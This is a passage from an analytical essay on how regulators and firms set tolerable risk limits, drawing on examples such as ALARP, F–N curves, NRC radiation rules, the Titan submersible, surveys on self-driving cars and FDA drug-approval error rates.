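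The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* also uses childhood mortality, but as a check on a limit of 1 in a million for people living near hazardous plants. Danish girls aged 6 to 12 have a yearly risk of death of slightly under 1 in 10,000, so a plant at the limit would add about 1% to that risk, which the agency considers low enough. The German method would give about 1 in 200,000 with the Danish mortality figure, half of what it gives with the German figure. The choice of twenty systems affects the result just as much, and it looks like a convention.

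The Dutch limit for the public is also 1 in a million, a hundred times stricter than the British ceiling, but the difference in practice is smaller. Spouge and colleagues attribute such gaps between limits partly to how each country's law treats ALARP. A British plant at the ceiling still has to cut its risk much further if it reasonably can, and HSE uses stricter figures when it advises on new housing near an existing plant.

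### ALARP and the value of a life

ALARP applies in the middle band. Its test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal ruling in the case of a miner named Edwards, who was killed when part of an unsupported roadway collapsed. The court held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

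Suppose 100 people live beside a chemical works, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of being killed by it. A blast wall would halve that risk for twenty years, saving an average of 100 × 1/40,000 × 20 = 0.05 lives. To compare this with the wall's price, the company needs a monetary value for a life. British practice in 2012 was to use £1.7 million, which makes the wall worth £85,000. A wall that cost £200,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, if "grossly" means a factor of three, the company must build any wall that costs up to £255,000. HSE has never fixed the factor. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, its nuclear inspectors suggested factors from two to ten for risks to the public, with higher factors for higher risks.

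The £1.7 million is a value of a statistical life, which safety engineers call the value of preventing a fatality. It does not measure what any particular person is worth. Viscusi would infer it from wages, but the British figure is based largely on a survey in the late 1990s in which fewer than 200 people said what they would pay for safer roads. Some countries have instead used the economic output lost when someone dies, or an index that combines national income with life expectancy.

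These methods give very different answers. In 2012 dollars, Spouge and colleagues list $2.8 million for British roads and railways, $4.5 million for Norwegian roads and $9.1 million for American ones. The international guidelines for shipping used $3 million, derived from 1998 statistics, which the paper recalculated with newer data as about $7 million. A lifeboat improvement costing $5 million per life saved would fail under the old figure but pass under the new one. Multiplying the British value by a disproportion factor of three gives $8.4 million, so a British company following ALARP may spend about as much as an American one following an ordinary cost-benefit test.

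### Accidents that kill many people at once

Authorities limit societal risk using an F–N curve, which plots the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people against N. Both axes are usually logarithmic, with each step a factor of ten, so the limit can be a straight line.

HSE defines its limit by a single point. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site should happen no more often than once in 5,000 years. HSE based this on its close study of Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived beside a cluster of oil, gas and chemical works. It treated the risk there as about the most that society had been prepared to tolerate.

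To limit larger accidents, someone has to choose the slope of a line through that point. A slope of −1 allows an accident that kills 500 or more people once in 50,000 years, while a slope of −2 allows one only once in 500,000 years. At a plant exactly on the first line, accidents that kill 500 to 5,000 people cause as many deaths on average as accidents that kill 50 to 500, about 0.023 a year. At a plant exactly on the second line, the larger accidents cause only a tenth as many deaths as the smaller ones. Choosing the steeper slope therefore means treating many deaths in one accident as worse than the same number spread over smaller accidents.

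The Danish agency gives two reasons for such an aversion. A very large accident can overwhelm the emergency services, so people die who would otherwise have survived, and it can destroy a community's ability to recover. But the agency concedes that nobody can quantify these effects and that no specific argument supports a slope of exactly two. It suggests that a slope of one might be enough for accidents with up to about five deaths, and that a slope steeper than two might suit those with more than 500 to 1,000.

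The limits that Spouge and colleagues collected show how far apart authorities are. For accidents killing at least 50 or at least 500 people, they work out as follows:

| Activity | Slope | 50 or more deaths, once in | 500 or more deaths, once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger and vehicle ferry | −1 | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| Hong Kong hazardous plant | −1 | 50,000 years | 500,000 years |
| Flemish hazardous plant | −2 | 250,000 years | 25 million years |
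| Dutch hazardous plant | −2 | 2.5 million years | 250 million years |

The ferry is a special case, because the people at risk are mostly its own passengers and the maritime limits explicitly allow for the benefits of shipping. The three types of plant are much more alike, yet their limits for 500 deaths differ by a factor of 500. It is unlikely that Dutch people mind disasters 500 times as much as people in Hong Kong. Spouge and colleagues note that no such limit is widely accepted, that authorities often ignore the ones they have, and that it would be better to treat them as guidelines than as rigid rules.

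### American reactors and aircraft

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, adopted safety goals in 1986 based on the principle that living near a reactor should add nothing significant to a person's other risks. Under these goals, a plant should raise the risk of dying quickly in an accident by no more than 0.1% for an average person living within a mile, and the risk of dying of cancer by no more than 0.1% for people living within ten miles.

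At the time, accidents killed about 1 American in 2,000 each year and cancer about 1 in 500. The goals are a thousandth of those rates, or 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000. The NRC reasoned that people with so little extra risk would have no special concern about living near a reactor. That guess is plausible, although the League members in Oregon had been alarmed by nuclear power even though they believed it killed hardly anyone.

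The goals are targets that guide the NRC's rules, and a plant does not lose its licence for missing one. Knochenhauer and colleagues found that nuclear regulators mostly treat such targets as guidance, because risk estimates are so uncertain. The estimates also tend to rise as analysts include more kinds of accident, so a plant can come to exceed a target without having changed.

The best-known limit for aircraft is one in a billion per flight hour, the highest probability that designers may allow for a catastrophic system failure. According to European guidance for designers, regulators derived it from past records, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, a number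 the guidance calls arbitrary, and divided the allowance equally among them.

The one-in-a-billion limit therefore means roughly that new aircraft should be no less safe than the old ones. It applies only to failures that the manufacturer has classed as catastrophic. Boeing put false activation of MCAS in lower classes, so the strictest limit never applied to the fault behind the 737 MAX crashes.

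### How much say the public had

The case for letting a public authority set these figures rests partly on legitimacy. A skier can avoid the risks of skiing by staying at home, but people who live near a chemical works can't individually refuse its risks, so they can only consent collectively. An authority can publish a draft limit with its reasons, and people can object to it and challenge it in court. If they still dislike the result, they can vote out the politicians who appointed the officials. A company's directors, by contrast, answer to its shareholders, and its neighbours usually have no right to see its risk calculations.

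Elections give the public little control over numerical risk limits, since hardly anyone chooses a government for its position on them. A majority can also vote for cheap electricity and leave a few villages to bear the risk. This is a good reason to limit each individual's risk as well as the total number of deaths, because an individual limit protects people who are outvoted.

There is a fairly good case that the public was involved in setting Britain's limits on risk to individuals, although people were responding to main figures that officials had already chosen. The inspector who held the Sizewell B inquiry recommended that HSE publish its thinking on tolerable risk. HSE did so in 1988, invited comments and issued a revised version in 1992, which added a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for the public near new nuclear stations. The main figures came from accident statistics and were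 already in the 1988 version.

The American process was more elaborate. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC held workshops, asked for comments on drafts and tested its goals for two years before adopting them. The 0.1% figure remained unchanged from the 1982 draft to the final version. The NRC had consulted many people, but it is hard to find any sign that those people would have chosen 0.1% over 1% or 0.01%.

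Passengers had no comparable part in deriving the figure for aircraft. Engineers derived it from the accident record and an assumption. The German and French railway rules are similar. The German rule combines mortality statistics with a convention about twenty systems, and the French rule makes existing practice the standard. The slope of two in Dutch and Flemish rules reflects a public attitude, the fear of disasters, but nobody measured how strong that fear was.

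So consultation explains surprisingly little about why limits are set at particular values. A limit that began as an engineer's guess can still be legitimate if people could see how it was made and had a real chance to change it. But limits based on existing practice carry forward whatever safety margins firms happened to have, which makes them a weak independent standard for judging those firms.

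### The overhaul of American nuclear regulation

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations. The aim was to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists more than two dozen rules and an 18-month deadline, in November 2026, for the final versions.

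The changes the NRC had completed by then were mostly procedural. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the first major change to the reactor regulations under the order lets applicants rely on test data from government demonstration reactors, though they must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their own reactor differs. A week later the NRC set timetables for hearings in which people contest a licence. These hearings often took years, and the NRC now aims to finish most within about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The safety standards stay the same, but hearings will start before the NRC's staff have finished their technical review, so objectors may have to argue their case before they can read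 the full assessment.

In November the NRC also announced that its independent committee of reactor experts would focus on novel and safety-significant issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman supporting the change. Whether these changes make reactors less safe depends on which problems the longer hearings and wider reviews used to catch.

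A radiation proposal published in July 2026 goes further because it would change how much risk the NRC tolerates. Existing rules limit nuclear workers to 5 rem a year (a rem is a unit of radiation dose) and set a much lower limit for the public. Even below those limits, operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a principle similar to ALARP. The NRC proposes to drop ALARA and keep the limits. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA, and that in July the NRC expected to finish its own rule within months.

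In the order, Trump objected to the science behind ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), the linear no-threshold model, in which every extra rem adds the same risk of cancer however small the total dose. But the NRC reviewed the model and kept it, as Zhang (2026) explains in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*. The NRC argues instead that operators had come to treat ALARA as "as low as possible" and spent a great deal of money for little benefit. The American Nuclear Society had made the same complaint. If the science is unchanged and operators no longer have to reduce doses as far as is reasonable, the NRC has changed how much risk it tolerates.

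The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was removing ambiguity, not lowering the safety standard. The agency also says the limits are well below the levels associated with known health effects (NRC, 2026). But under the model the NRC is keeping, a worker who received the full 5 rem in a year would have roughly a 1 in 340 added chance of fatal cancer. This is about three times HSE's ceiling for workers, although the cancer would come years later. When the NRC last overhauled these rules, in 1991, it set the worker limit so that the risk would roughly match the risk of death in other industries. That comparison makes sense only if most workers receive far less than the limit, and ALARA helped keep their doses down.

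The limits would be somewhat less fixed than Nieh suggested. The NRC would allow higher public doses in particular cases and let some workers exceed their annual limit if they stayed within a multi-year limit. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that the NRC would also raise the dose limits for radioactive releases from plants. But existing operators could keep their present programmes, and Nieh expected little change at the large reactors already running.

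The NRC estimates that the change would save a modest $10.5 million or so a year, nearly all of it for industry. As an example of a reasonable price for avoiding radiation, it gives $5,200 per person-rem, or one rem received by one person. That figure comes from multiplying a value of $9 million per life by a 5.8 in 10,000 chance that one rem causes a fatal cancer. By these figures, the change would be worthwhile if it added less than about 2,000 person-rem a year, which would cause about 1.2 cancer deaths.

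Critics such as Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, reject the bargain. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), he objects that the NRC would expose workers and the public to more radiation just to save the industry money. Saving money is a legitimate reason to stop cutting a risk, and both ALARA and ALARP allow for it. His objection is stronger for people living nearby, who would bear some of the extra risk while the operators kept most of the savings.

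An elected president is entitled to ask for a different balance between safety and energy. If he weren't, the argument that regulators answer to voters would mean little. The NRC also published its reasons and took comments for 45 days. The Energy Department made a similar change without a public rulemaking, so the people affected had no formal chance to object. A later president could order the NRC to tighten the rules again, but a reactor designed under the looser ones may run for sixty years, and adding thicker shielding later costs far more than building it in from the start.

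## Whether a stricter public limit proves that firms' margins were too thin

Official limits depend partly on how much risk people will put up with, as the NRC's plan to drop ALARA shows. A company whose margin is thinner than the rules require can use this in its defence:

1. An official limit expresses how much risk the public tolerates.
2. A firm and its customers may reasonably tolerate more.
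3. If the firm's margin is thinner than the limit, that difference in tolerance explains why.
4. A difference in tolerance is not a failure by the firm.

Therefore a stricter public limit doesn't show that the firm's margin was too thin.

Taken literally, the conclusion is correct. A stricter public limit doesn't by itself prove that firms' margins were too thin, since the limit could be stricter than anyone needs. But people who make this argument usually want to show that the gap is *only* a matter of preference, and that depends on the third premise, which is the weakest.

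The first premise is partly true, although several official limits came from accident records and engineers' conventions. The second is plainly true of many customers, since people who climb mountains or ride motorbikes accept risks that most of their neighbours would refuse. It is harder to apply to a company, whose tolerance for risk depends largely on what its owners stand to lose. The owner of the $20 billion plant would choose a thinner margin than the plant's neighbours even if he felt the same way about danger. The third premise omits this. The truth of the fourth depends on who gets hurt.

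### Three meanings of "too thin"

People call a safety margin "too thin" when it is thinner than informed customers would choose, thinner than the margin that minimises total cost, or thinner than the public will accept. A product can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Even well-informed customers would want the plant to spend nothing on safety if they lived far away and paid for safety through the price. With no such spending, the chance of an accident would be 1 in 100 a year. The firm's choice of 1 in 200 is safer, but still ten times as dangerous as the margin that minimises total cost. Customer satisfaction is therefore a good defence of a firm's margin only when the customers are the people in danger.

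The public can also reject a product that reduces total harm. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that self-driving cars need to cause fewer deaths per mile but that this won't be enough for public acceptance, partly because the remaining risk may be concentrated in "hot spots". Suppose such cars cut a city's road deaths from 40 a year to 25, but raise pedestrian deaths from 5 to 10. Many people would refuse that trade, and a regulator should take their objection seriously because it is unfair for more pedestrians to die so that people in cars can be safer.

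### Dividing the gap

Suppose the public treats a catastrophe at the plant as three times as bad as its cost implies, so that $20 billion of harm counts as $60 billion. The best margin in the cost model is then the x that minimises 10x + 600e^(−x).

| Whose losses count | Loss counted | Chance of an accident per year | Safety spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own | $2 billion | 1 in 200 | $7 million |
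| Everyone's, at plain cost | $20 billion | 1 in 2,000 | $30 million |
| Everyone's, with catastrophe counted three times | $60 billion | 1 in 6,000 | $41 million |

A limit of 1 in 6,000 is thirty times stricter than the firm's choice. A factor of ten is the incentive gap, which exists because the firm's losses are capped at a tenth of the harm. The counter-argument explains only the remaining factor of three, the tolerance gap, which would exist even if the firm had to pay for all the harm.

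Meeting the limit would cost the firm another $34 million a year. The first $23 million closes the incentive gap and achieves 93% of the reduction in accidents. The last $11 million prevents about $7 million of expected harm, if catastrophes are given no extra weight. By that measure, society would waste about $4 million a year, so the firm could reasonably object to this last part.

The incentive gap isn't always larger than the gap in risk tolerance. If a firm expected to pay for all the harm it might do, the whole difference would come from risk tolerance. Working out how much each contributes in a real case means estimating how much harm an accident would do and how much of it the firm would pay for, given its assets, its insurance and any legal cap, and an opinion poll can't provide either estimate.

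This division also assumes that the firm knows its own risk. A firm that underestimates the risk, as Boeing seems to have done with MCAS, can set a margin that is too thin even by its own standards.

### The Titan

The American company OceanGate used a submersible called the Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. On 18 June 2023 the Titan imploded about 3,350 metres down, killing all five people aboard, including the pilot, OceanGate's chief executive Stockton Rush.

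The counter-argument seems to fit this case well. The customers had signed a waiver that contained the word "death" nine times, called the vessel experimental and warned that no regulatory body had certified it. They could withdraw at any time. Nobody lived near the wreck. Rush was also risking his own life, so it is hard to say that he had too little to lose.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) makes the consent look much weaker. OceanGate sometimes emailed a draft of the waiver in advance, but customers typically signed only after they had paid and travelled to the port. The investigators concluded that OceanGate chose this timing to pressure customers. Those on the last dive signed aboard the support ship on the way to the wreck, and the investigators could not tell whether they had seen a copy before.

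The information was also misleading. According to the waiver, the submersible had made fewer than 90 dives, 13 of them to the depth of the Titanic. The count of deep dives was correct, but the hull then in use had made only 35 dives in total. OceanGate had retired an earlier hull after finding a large crack in it in 2019. When it cancelled that year's expedition, it told customers about a problem with the support ship but not about the crack. Rush also claimed large safety margins that nobody had confirmed.

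OceanGate could not have given its customers an accurate figure for the risk. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, the company did not know how long the carbon-fibre hull would stay safe under repeated dives. It had tested the full-size hull four times in a pressure chamber, whereas normal practice is hundreds or even thousands of cycles. Thirteen safe dives to the wreck rule out, at 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 1 in 5 per dive. That calculation also assumes a constant risk, but the hull was probably accumulating damage with each dive.

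OceanGate's decision to leave the Titan outdoors without a cover is especially hard to explain as a taste for adventure. The submersible was stored in Newfoundland from July 2022 until February 2023, in rain, snow and repeated frosts. The storage company quoted $1,750 for a protective cover, but OceanGate never bought it. Canadian investigators could not establish whether the weather damaged the hull. Even so, a customer willing to accept a 1 in 100 chance of death to see the Titanic would still want the company to buy the cover, because the saving gave that customer almost nothing in return. On this evidence, the Titan's margin probably fell short even by the test most favourable to a firm, which is whether informed customers would have chosen a margin that thin.

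OceanGate made its own version of the counter-argument about certification by classification societies, private bodies that set standards for ships and submersibles and inspect vessels against them. In 2019 the company wrote on its blog that approving a new design this way often took several years, and that educating outsiders about every innovation before real-world testing was "an anathema to rapid innovation". Standards written for steel and titanium do fit carbon fibre badly, but that is a reason to test a new material more before carrying passengers, and OceanGate tested it less.

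OceanGate had hardly any public limit to break. Smellie (2026), in *Safety board report says Titan submersible operated with no federal oversight*, reports that Canada's transport department knew Titan was operating from St. John's but did not oversee it. Eleven ships and four aircraft searched more than 12,000 square nautical miles of ocean after the accident, so some of the burden fell on people other than OceanGate and its customers.

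### What consent requires

Suppose a customer would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of death on a dive, and the true chance is 1 in 50. If the seller calls the vessel very safe and she buys a ticket, we can't infer from her purchase whether she would accept a risk of 1 in 50. She can consent to an unmeasured risk only if she knows it is unmeasured and can refuse without losing a large deposit.

A seller who holds all the information about a risk has a reason to understate it. A waiver makes this problem worse by reducing what the seller will pay if the estimate is wrong. Customers who want to take an unusual risk may therefore still need an outsider, such as a regulator, to check the seller's estimate. The regulator could do this and still let customers decide how much risk to accept.

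Experimental drugs for dying patients support the counter-argument better than the Titan does. Suppose a patient with no approved treatment left has a 90% chance of dying within a year. A new drug would cure 20% of such patients, kill 10% at once and do nothing for the rest. Taking it raises her chance of surviving the year from 10% to 27%. No regulator would approve a headache pill that killed one user in ten, but this patient would be sensible to take the drug, and a limit designed for headache pills would seriously harm her.

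Since 2018, American law has allowed people with life-threatening illnesses to ask a manufacturer directly for a drug that has passed the first phase of human testing, if they have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial. They must give written informed consent, but they don't need the drug regulator's permission. But first-phase trials are usually small and mainly examine dosage and side effects, so neither the patient nor the company may know whether the true cure rate is anywhere near 20%. If many people get a drug outside trials, it may also take longer to find out whether it works, which affects future patients.

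One of the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's principles is that other people's activities should not significantly increase the risks of someone's daily life without that person's consent. People who live beside a chemical plant have not formally agreed to its risks. They couldn't have known how large the risk was when they bought their houses, and some of them were probably there before the plant, which weakens any claim by the company that they accepted the risk by buying cheap houses nearby.

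The firm's own tolerance for risk should not decide the limit for these neighbours, because the risk is to them. If they want a limit of 1 in 6,000 and the firm thinks 1 in 2,000 is enough, the firm may still be quite reasonable, and nobody should call it reckless for failing to guess a limit that no one had announced.

### How safe people say machines must be

Self-driving cars are a good place to look for a tolerance gap because people can compare them with a familiar risk. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 survey of a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK. It asked whether they would be willing to use a self-driving car, depending on how it compared with a "competent and careful human driver".

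| The self-driving car is | Willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

In other experiments, participants in China and South Korea wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, or to have 75% to 80% fewer accidents. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) summarises research that attributes such demands to distrust of algorithms, stronger moral outrage when a machine causes harm, and a feeling that it is better for a human to be in control in a crash even if the outcome is the same.

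People demand much less safety when asked a different question. Electronic Specifier's *Drivers lack proper ADAS understanding with new purchases* describes related British research in which support for widespread use of self-driving cars rose from under half to nearly three-quarters if the cars would reduce deaths and serious injuries by just 5%. Someone can support the cars as a policy and refuse to ride in one without contradicting themselves. But a regulator who wanted to know how much safety the public demands could arrive at 5% or 80%, depending on which question people were asked.

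Many polls ask only about comfort. The Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* reports that 71% of 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026 would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in one. In a poll of 1,002 American adults in August 2025, YouGov found that 78% would choose a taxi with a human driver if cost and convenience were equal. These answers show reluctance, but a regulator can't learn from them what accident rate would overcome it.

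The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) draws on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, three for drivers and three for non-drivers. Researchers asked participants about the British legal requirement that self-driving vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Most participants rejected the average driver as too low a standard. They accepted "careful and competent" once they understood that it meant better than average, though many still found the phrase vague. A UK Parliament committee had earlier called the proposed standard "too weak and too vague".

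Surveys about advanced AI tend to measure how likely people think a disaster is, rather than how unlikely it must be before they will accept the technology. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two such results. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The audience at a Harvard event, who answered a slightly different question by choosing from bands of probability, gave a median of 40–60% before the discussion. Neither result can serve as a risk limit, because someone who believes the chance is 5% might consider that intolerable or might think the benefits are worth it.

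### Whether opinions this changeable can support a limit

A company could reply that public tolerance is too unstable to bind anyone, and that the people who measure it partly create it. The British workshops give this reply some support. Confidence in the standard rose after the organisers showed participants a graph that placed a careful and competent driver well above the average one. A different graph might have led to a different level of confidence.

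Experience also seems to make people more comfortable with self-driving cars. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a survey of 8,567 American adults from February and March 2026. Among people who had ridden in a self-driving car, 72% would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of everyone else. Some of this difference must exist because nervous people avoid the cars. It is hard to attribute the rest to learning about safety, because American roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles, and riders can't learn anything about a risk that small from a few pleasant trips.

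Some of what looks like low tolerance may also be distrust. In the Asian experiments, when a self-driving and a human-driven vehicle had the same safety record, people accepted less risk from the self-driving one mainly because they trusted it less. A buyer who suspects that a manufacturer has exaggerated its safety figures threefold may ask for a car advertised as three times as safe as her own driving, just to get one that is equally safe. Independent checks could shrink the tolerance gap without changing anyone's attitude to danger. The British participants distrusted information from manufacturers and put most trust in independent certification and real-world results.

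So the company is right that nobody should treat a multiplier of three as a precise measurement. But its reply also weakens the counter-argument, whose first premise was that the limit reflects what the public tolerates. If the public has no settled tolerance, the company can't explain a thirtyfold gap simply as a difference between its preference and the public's. Companies also help shape public tolerance, as Rush did when he told customers that the Titan had large safety margins.

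People's views about who should decide seem steadier than their views about what the number should be. Three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI, and those who had ridden in a self-driving car were as likely to want this as those who hadn't. The British workshop participants thought government should set the standard, and in research described by Electronic Specifier, only 30% of the British public trusted manufacturers to assess themselves. In a 2024 survey of AI experts, 51% to 78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These findings support the claim that an outside authority has more right to choose than manufacturers do, though they don't show that it would choose well.

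An authority can also act without knowing the multiplier exactly. For the plant, a multiplier of one gives a limit of 1 in 2,000, and a multiplier of ten gives 1 in 20,000. Even the looser limit is ten times stricter than the firm's choice of 1 in 200. The $20 billion figure for harm also depends partly on opinion, because it includes a value for people's lives, but the harm would have to be as low as $2 billion for the firm's choice to be right.

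## How regulators set the level wrongly

Most people want an outside authority to decide how safe is safe enough, but the case for regulators also depends on their setting better limits than firms would. Regulators get limits wrong in several ways, and some of their mistakes cause deaths.

### Blame for the harm people can see

Suppose a new heart drug would save 1,000 people a year, and the regulator takes two extra years to make sure it is safe. About 2,000 people die who could have lived, but nobody can name them, and most of their families never learn that the drug existed. If the regulator instead approves a drug that kills 50 people, newspapers print the victims' photographs and politicians want to know who signed the approval. An official who cares about her career will therefore ask for more evidence than she would if she were only trying to save the most lives.

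Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies in Europe around 1960, shows how regulators are rewarded for caution. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept it off the American market because she thought the tests were inadequate, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. She deserved it, but a regulator would probably not get a medal for approving a good drug six months early. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* quotes a spokesman for the American Medical Association who warned that long trials of a valuable drug could lead to more deaths than knowing its exact side effects would prevent.

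### The 1962 drug law

American manufacturers already had to show that a new drug was safe. After thalidomide, Congress also made them prove that it worked, gave the FDA control over tests on people, and removed the deadline by which the agency had to object. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to determine whether patients gained from these changes.

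The number of drugs with a new active ingredient fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted a model to data from the years up to 1962. In the model, the number of new drugs depended mainly on how many prescriptions pharmacies had recently sold. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

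Losing those drugs would have done no harm if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if manufacturers had been overselling bad drugs, doctors would have found out and demand would have dropped within a few years. Demand hardly dropped. He also looked at the lists of drugs that state welfare programmes paid for, which expert committees helped draw up. Illinois listed 31% of the drugs introduced before the law and 27% of those after it, so the FDA's new test did not seem to be selecting drugs that other experts preferred.

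He estimated that the lost drugs were worth $300–400 million a year and that weaker price competition cost about $50 million. Patients also wasted less money on useless drugs, but he thought this saved them well under $100 million. The net effect was like a 5% to 10% tax on all the medicines Americans bought.

Peltzman's method depends on doctors learning from experience. Seidman points out that a doctor generally can't learn much about a drug without a large controlled experiment, and a doctor who can't tell that a drug is useless will keep prescribing it. Peltzman had some evidence of learning: drugs that the American Medical Association doubted, or thought no better than cheaper ones, lost about 13% of their market share each year. But the AMA had such doubts about 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 and only 9 of 94 from 1964–70, which offers some support for the law. Peltzman found this suggestive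 and looked further. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, he estimated that waste on the doubtful drugs cancelled about a third of what patients gained from new drugs, both before and after the law. He concluded that the law had reduced waste only by reducing the number of new drugs.

In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas object that Peltzman blamed the law for the entire unexplained fall in new drugs. Companies might have been running out of easy discoveries, thalidomide had frightened doctors and manufacturers, and better science was making safety tests more expensive anyway. They proposed a comparison with Britain, which had similar companies but different rules. Peltzman cites figures showing that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. A worldwide shortage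 of discoveries should have hit both countries, so the law probably caused much of the fall.

The $300–400 million figure leaves out drug safety, which is what most people wanted from the law. Peltzman covered safety in a larger study and concluded that including it made the law look worse. Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative, because nobody knows how many disasters the law prevented. The evidence that the FDA became too slow is fairly good, but the claim that patients would have been better off without the law is much less certain. *Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent paper, finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits, which at least shows how much people can lose from a delay.

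### The right error rate depends on the disease

A regulator that uses a trial to judge a drug can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. For a trial of a given size, reducing the chance of one mistake raises the chance of the other. The usual standard allows a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, whatever disease it is meant to treat.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the error rate that would do patients the least harm. For pancreatic cancer, a useless drug would have a 23.9% to 27.8% chance of passing at that rate. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, the chance would be only 1.2% to 1.5%.

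*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version, shows where such numbers come from. It scores the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, based on how many patients die and how badly the rest suffer. The side effects of treatment score 0.07 on the same scale. For a patient with pancreatic cancer, missing a drug that works is therefore about ten times as bad as taking a harmful drug that doesn't work. For a patient with prostate cancer, missing the drug that works is slightly less bad than taking the harmful one.

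| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

Of the 25 diseases in that version, the 2.5% standard is too strict for 20 and too lax for five.

The calculation assumes that half of the drugs entering these trials work. With the pancreatic cancer threshold, about 22% of the approved drugs would be useless. If only one candidate in ten worked, 72% of the drugs approved at that threshold would be useless, and the best threshold would be much stricter. The calculation also assumes that every drug has the same side effects. These assumptions are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but they don't justify using one error rate for every disease.

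The FDA's real standard was often much stricter than 2.5%, because it traditionally wanted two successful trials. A useless drug has a 0.06% chance of passing both (2.5% of 2.5%), and a standard that strict would be too strict for all 25 diseases. In February 2026 two of the agency's leaders announced that one trial, plus other supporting evidence, would become the default. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) argues that biologists now understand how drugs work well enough that a second trial is usually unnecessary. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials were unhappy with how the agency had developed and announced the policy. For pancreatic cancer the change is in the right direction. For diabetes, a single trial at the 2.5% level may be too lax, unless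 the supporting evidence screens out many of the useless drugs.

This does not justify letting manufacturers choose the error rate, because they can earn money from a useless drug until doctors notice. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board including patients estimate how bad each kind of mistake is, and that FDA officials still make the decision.

### What a year of life costs

If regulators were consistent, they would spend about the same to save a year of life from one danger as from another. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States, covering medicine, accidents and toxic substances. Some saved more money than they cost. The most expensive, controlling chloroform from paper mills, cost $99 billion per year of life saved.

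Tengs gave more examples in a later report for the NCPA, a think tank that favoured free markets. Screening black newborns for sickle-cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, heart transplants cost $158,000, and seat belts on school buses cost $2.8 million. The 185 measures for which she had national figures together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved about 1.2 million years. Her co-author John Graham called the waste "statistical murder" and put it at 60,000 deaths a year.

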